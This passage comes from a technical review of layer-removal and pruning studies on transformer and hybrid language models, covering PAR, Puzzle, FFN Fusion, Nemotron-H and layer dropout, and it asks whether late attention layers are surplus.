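| 32 layers, Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 16 / 6 | 22.7 / 22.7 |
| 36 layers, Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 18 / 7 | 18.4 / 18.4 |
| 24 layers, enwik8 (bits per character) | 12 / 5 | 1.10 / 1.11 |
| 24 layers, text8 (bits per character) | 12 / 5 | 1.18 / 1.18 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 12 / 5 | 88.4 / 87.4 |
| BERT, SST-2 (sentiment) | 12 / 5 | 91.5 / 91.6 |
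| BERT, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 12 / 5 | 88.7 / 89.2 |

Lower scores are better in the first four rows and higher scores in the last three. The largest loss was one point on SQuAD, where the removal experiments also found that models depended on attention in late layers.

The 32-layer PAR model has 200 million parameters, compared with 192 million for the ordinary one, because an MLP layer is larger than the attention layer it replaces. The extra parameters may partly make up for the missing attention. With longer training, PAR fell slightly behind, reaching a validation perplexity of 22.4 compared with 22.2 for the ordinary model.

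There is weaker evidence for where attention layers should go than for how many a model needs. Mandava and colleagues report no model with the same 6 attention layers spread over the full depth or packed into the top, so the evidence for favoring the first two thirds comes from the six searches. They also retrained the sandwich transformer in their own set-up, and its advantage almost vanished (22.6 compared with 22.7). Putting more attention low in the model seems to do no harm, but its benefit depends on the set-up. All of these models are also tiny by current standards.

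### Removing attention from large models and retraining

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker NVIDIA, applied a similar search to much larger, already trained models. It started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and prepared a set of more efficient substitutes for every layer. An attention layer could keep all 8 of its key-value heads, keep only 4, 2 or 1, be replaced by a single linear map, or be removed. An MLP layer could shrink to as little as 10% of its width, be replaced by a linear map, or be removed.

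The method then has four steps:

1. It trains each substitute separately to imitate the part of the model that it replaces.
2. It puts each substitute into the otherwise intact model and measures how much the predictions change.
3. An optimisation program chooses one version of every layer so that the sum of these changes is as small as possible while the model meets set limits on memory and speed.
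4. The assembled model trains as a whole to match the original's predictions and internal states, a procedure called distillation.

When Bercovich and colleagues varied the required speed, the program completely removed some attention layers even at lenient targets, but it never completely removed an MLP layer. This is consistent with the usual result, but the program's choices didn't depend only on what each layer contributes. Removing an attention layer also frees the memory that holds its keys and values, which helps the model meet the search's limits. The program could also save computation by narrowing an MLP layer instead of deleting it. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on later models made with the same method, likewise describes removing attention and compressing MLP layers as the most effective changes for overall speed and memory.

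*FFN Fusion* (Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues, 2025) reports the depths at which the search removed attention from two Llama models. The table lists the long runs of consecutive blocks without attention, with blocks numbered from zero.

| Original model | Blocks | Runs without attention | Size after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 80 | 42–51 and 53–70 | 49 billion parameters |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 66–115 | 253 billion parameters |

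In both models, the runs start just above the middle and end about nine tenths of the way up. Zhang and colleagues' search removed attention from nearly the same part of Llama-3-70B, but it couldn't remove any from the lowest 40% of the model. Puzzle had no such restriction, so its similar result makes it more likely that removing attention does the least harm in the upper middle of these models.

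Some attention layers outside that region can also be removed. The 253-billion-parameter model has half as many attention layers as the original, so the search must have removed about a dozen outside the long run. In another model, with 51 billion parameters and made from Llama-3.1-70B, the search reduced computation in both the attention and MLP layers of blocks 0 to 15 and left blocks 16 to 42 at full capacity. If early attention were uniformly the most valuable, the search should not have reduced it in the first blocks.

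The attention-free runs also give a rare view of what MLP layers do without new information from other tokens. Normally each MLP layer receives the residual stream after the previous one has added its output. Bercovich and colleagues instead gave a whole group of MLP layers the same input x and added up their outputs:

new stream = x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x) + … + MLPₙ(x)

In the 253-billion-parameter model, they merged 49 consecutive MLP layers into four such groups. Before any retraining, MMLU accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 8.83 to 8.35. In the 49-billion-parameter model, merging 26 MLP layers into three groups lowered a combined score by 3.5%. Deleting 15 of those layers instead lowered it by 5%, and deleting 20 lowered it by 8.7%.

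Those MLP layers therefore contribute something, but mostly don't build on one another's results. This fits a late phase of processing within each position, though the layers seem to make many small additions in parallel rather than work in successive steps. The last MLP layer of each run was an exception. Including both last layers in the merged groups lowered the 49-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score from 8.25 to 7.30. In the smaller model's upper run, the last MLP layer is in block 70, just before attention resumes.

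### What healing recovers

Brief retraining after the cut, called healing, can recover much of the lost performance. The table shows two models made with Puzzle, before and after the final distillation of the whole model. The "before" scores were measured after each substitute layer had been trained separately.

| | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 81.7 | 8.93 |
| 51-billion-parameter version, before | 78.4 | 8.67 |
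| 51-billion-parameter version, after | 80.2 | 8.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4 | 8.34 |
| Smaller version, before | 65.3 | 7.29 |
| Smaller version, after | 65.5 | 8.25 |

In both cases, healing restored conversation quality to about its original level, but the smaller model recovered almost none of its lost MMLU accuracy. This may be because the search had also narrowed its MLP layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, and a short training run may not be enough to restore that knowledge.

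The final distillation of the 51-billion-parameter model took 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15 trillion used to train the original. After only 3.7 billion tokens, the model reached 98.8% of the original's average on these two tests. When Bercovich and colleagues limited the search to deleting layers, without substitutes or training, MMLU accuracy fell to 75.4% at a similar speed.

This quick recovery shows that a model can work with fewer attention layers, but not whether the original model used the removed layers, because retraining may have enabled the remaining ones to compensate. Determining whether the original used them requires measurements made before any retraining.

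The recovery is less complete for long texts. Bercovich and colleagues gave the 49-billion-parameter model extra training on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, then tested it on RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining information in long inputs. It matched the original at 16,000 tokens and kept 98.3% of the original's score at 64,000 and 95.0% at 128,000. The loss grows with length, as one would expect if some of the removed attention layers had been fetching distant information. But the extra training used only 5 billion tokens at each of the two greatest lengths, so the loss may instead be due to too little training.

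### Hybrid models with a few attention layers

Some recent models have few attention layers from the start. They're called hybrids because most of the layers that move information between tokens are of another kind, usually state-space layers. A state-space layer reads the text from left to right and keeps a running summary, called the state:

new state = A × old state + B × current input

If A is 0.5, B is 1 and the inputs are 8, 0 and 0, the state goes from 8 to 4 to 2, so the first token's influence fades. In Mamba, the best-known design, A and B depend on the current token, which lets the layer keep some information and overwrite the rest. The state has a fixed size, so its memory use doesn't grow with the text. An attention layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token and can look up any of them directly.

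In a hybrid, attention is therefore no longer the only way to move information between positions. A model with only four attention layers can still have many layers that do this if it also has many Mamba layers.

Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning*, measured the importance of each layer in Nemotron-H 8B, an NVIDIA hybrid. Its 52 layers, counting attention, Mamba and MLP layers separately, include roughly four attention layers (about 8%). They removed one layer at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model, averaged over 256 text samples.

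The layers at the start and end of the model mattered most, as in ordinary transformers. The first attention layer was among the least important layers, but each later attention layer mattered more than the layers next to it. In the middle of the model, MLP layers mattered more than the Mamba layers beside them.

Both findings about attention differ from the pattern in ordinary transformers, where removing the first attention layer does by far the most damage and removing later ones often does almost none. The first attention layer probably matters less in this model because Mamba layers can also combine neighbouring tokens, so the model doesn't depend on attention for that early step. The later attention layers may matter more because few other layers in the model can look up an exact earlier token.

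Even these few attention layers have some spare capacity. When Taghibakhshi and colleagues removed half of the 32 heads in each attention layer without retraining, the prediction loss rose from 1.17 to 1.28. Removing half of the heads in the Mamba layers raised it to 9.04, though that cut affects many more layers.

The researchers also removed between 4 and 26 of the least important layers and retrained each shortened model with 126 billion tokens of distillation. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed, but mathematics and coding got much worse, especially when more than 8 layers were removed. Because most attention layers ranked as more important than their neighbours, these cuts probably removed mainly Mamba and MLP layers. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of depth than about attention. Narrowing the layers worked better than removing them. At about 4 billion parameters,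 a narrowed model with all 52 layers reached a loss of 1.38, compared with 1.53 for a model with 26 full-width layers.

Hybrids are now used at large scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) reports that NVIDIA left all the attention layers unchanged when it applied Puzzle to a smaller model of the same family. The stated reason was that the model already needed little memory for keys and values, so the decision doesn't show what those layers do.

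### Training a model to tolerate removal

Training with layer dropout, the random skipping of layers used in LayerDrop, can make a model tolerate layer removal. *Don't Drop Dropout* reports more than 2,400 training runs with this method, on models with 271 million to 3.9 billion parameters and up to 116 billion tokens. With well-chosen settings for where and when to skip layers, the largest model reached a lower validation loss than usual with 20% less training compute.

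The trained models could skip middle layers, stop before the last layer, or use a shortened version of themselves to draft text for the full model to check. These shortcuts made them up to 1.7 times as fast with negligible loss of accuracy.

The results concern layers in general, so they don't show whether layer dropout would narrow the gap between attention and MLP layers. They do make it harder to infer a layer's role directly from how well the model tolerates its removal. A model trained with layer dropout can do well without a layer that contributes in the full model, because the other layers were trained with that layer sometimes missing. If dropout made MLP layers as easy to remove as attention layers, that wouldn't show that MLP layers had stopped computing.

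### Surplus attention or a fixed role for each depth?

Removing late attention layers does little damage, which could mean that late layers no longer need to move information between tokens. Alternatively, ordinary transformers may have more attention layers than they need. Suppose a task takes three lookups, and any attention layer in the upper half of the model can learn to do one of them. A model with sixteen such layers can spread or duplicate the work, so removing one has little effect. A model with only three needs all of them, so removing any one loses a lookup.

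Nemotron-H fits the surplus explanation, since it has few attention layers and removing most of them, including those in the later part of the model, hurts performanceSubstantially. The PAR transformer fits it too, because 6 attention layers were enough where the usual design has 16. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary transformer has as many MLP layers as attention layers, and the MLP layers are usually harder to remove. Either the model must have more attention layers than it needs for what attention does, or each MLP layer must hold more that is hard to replace.

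The position of attention layers also seems to matter. Press and colleagues' experiments with random layer orders and Mandava and colleagues' searches both favoured attention in the lower part of the model, and Puzzle removed its long runs of attention from the upper middle. The spare attention layers in ordinary models therefore seem to be concentrated in the upper middle. But those layers may have little to do only because the model has plenty of attention lower down. A model with very few attention layers may use all of them, wherever they are.

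The comparison with Nemotron-H is also loose. Its attention layers rank high relative to its Mamba and MLP layers, not relative to the attention layers of a matching transformer. It is also a single model, and it differs from Llama in its training data and almost everything else. *DASH* (2026), a method for designing hybrids, makes the related argument that designers should search for the whole arrangement of attention layers directly instead of assembling it from scores for isolated layers.

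A cleaner test would train several models of the same size on the same text, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 evenly spaced attention layers and state-space layers in the remaining positions, then remove each attention layer in turn. If models simply have more attention layers than they need, removing a late one should hurt performance more in the models with fewer. But if late layers don't need to move information between tokens, removing one should do little harm even in the model with four.
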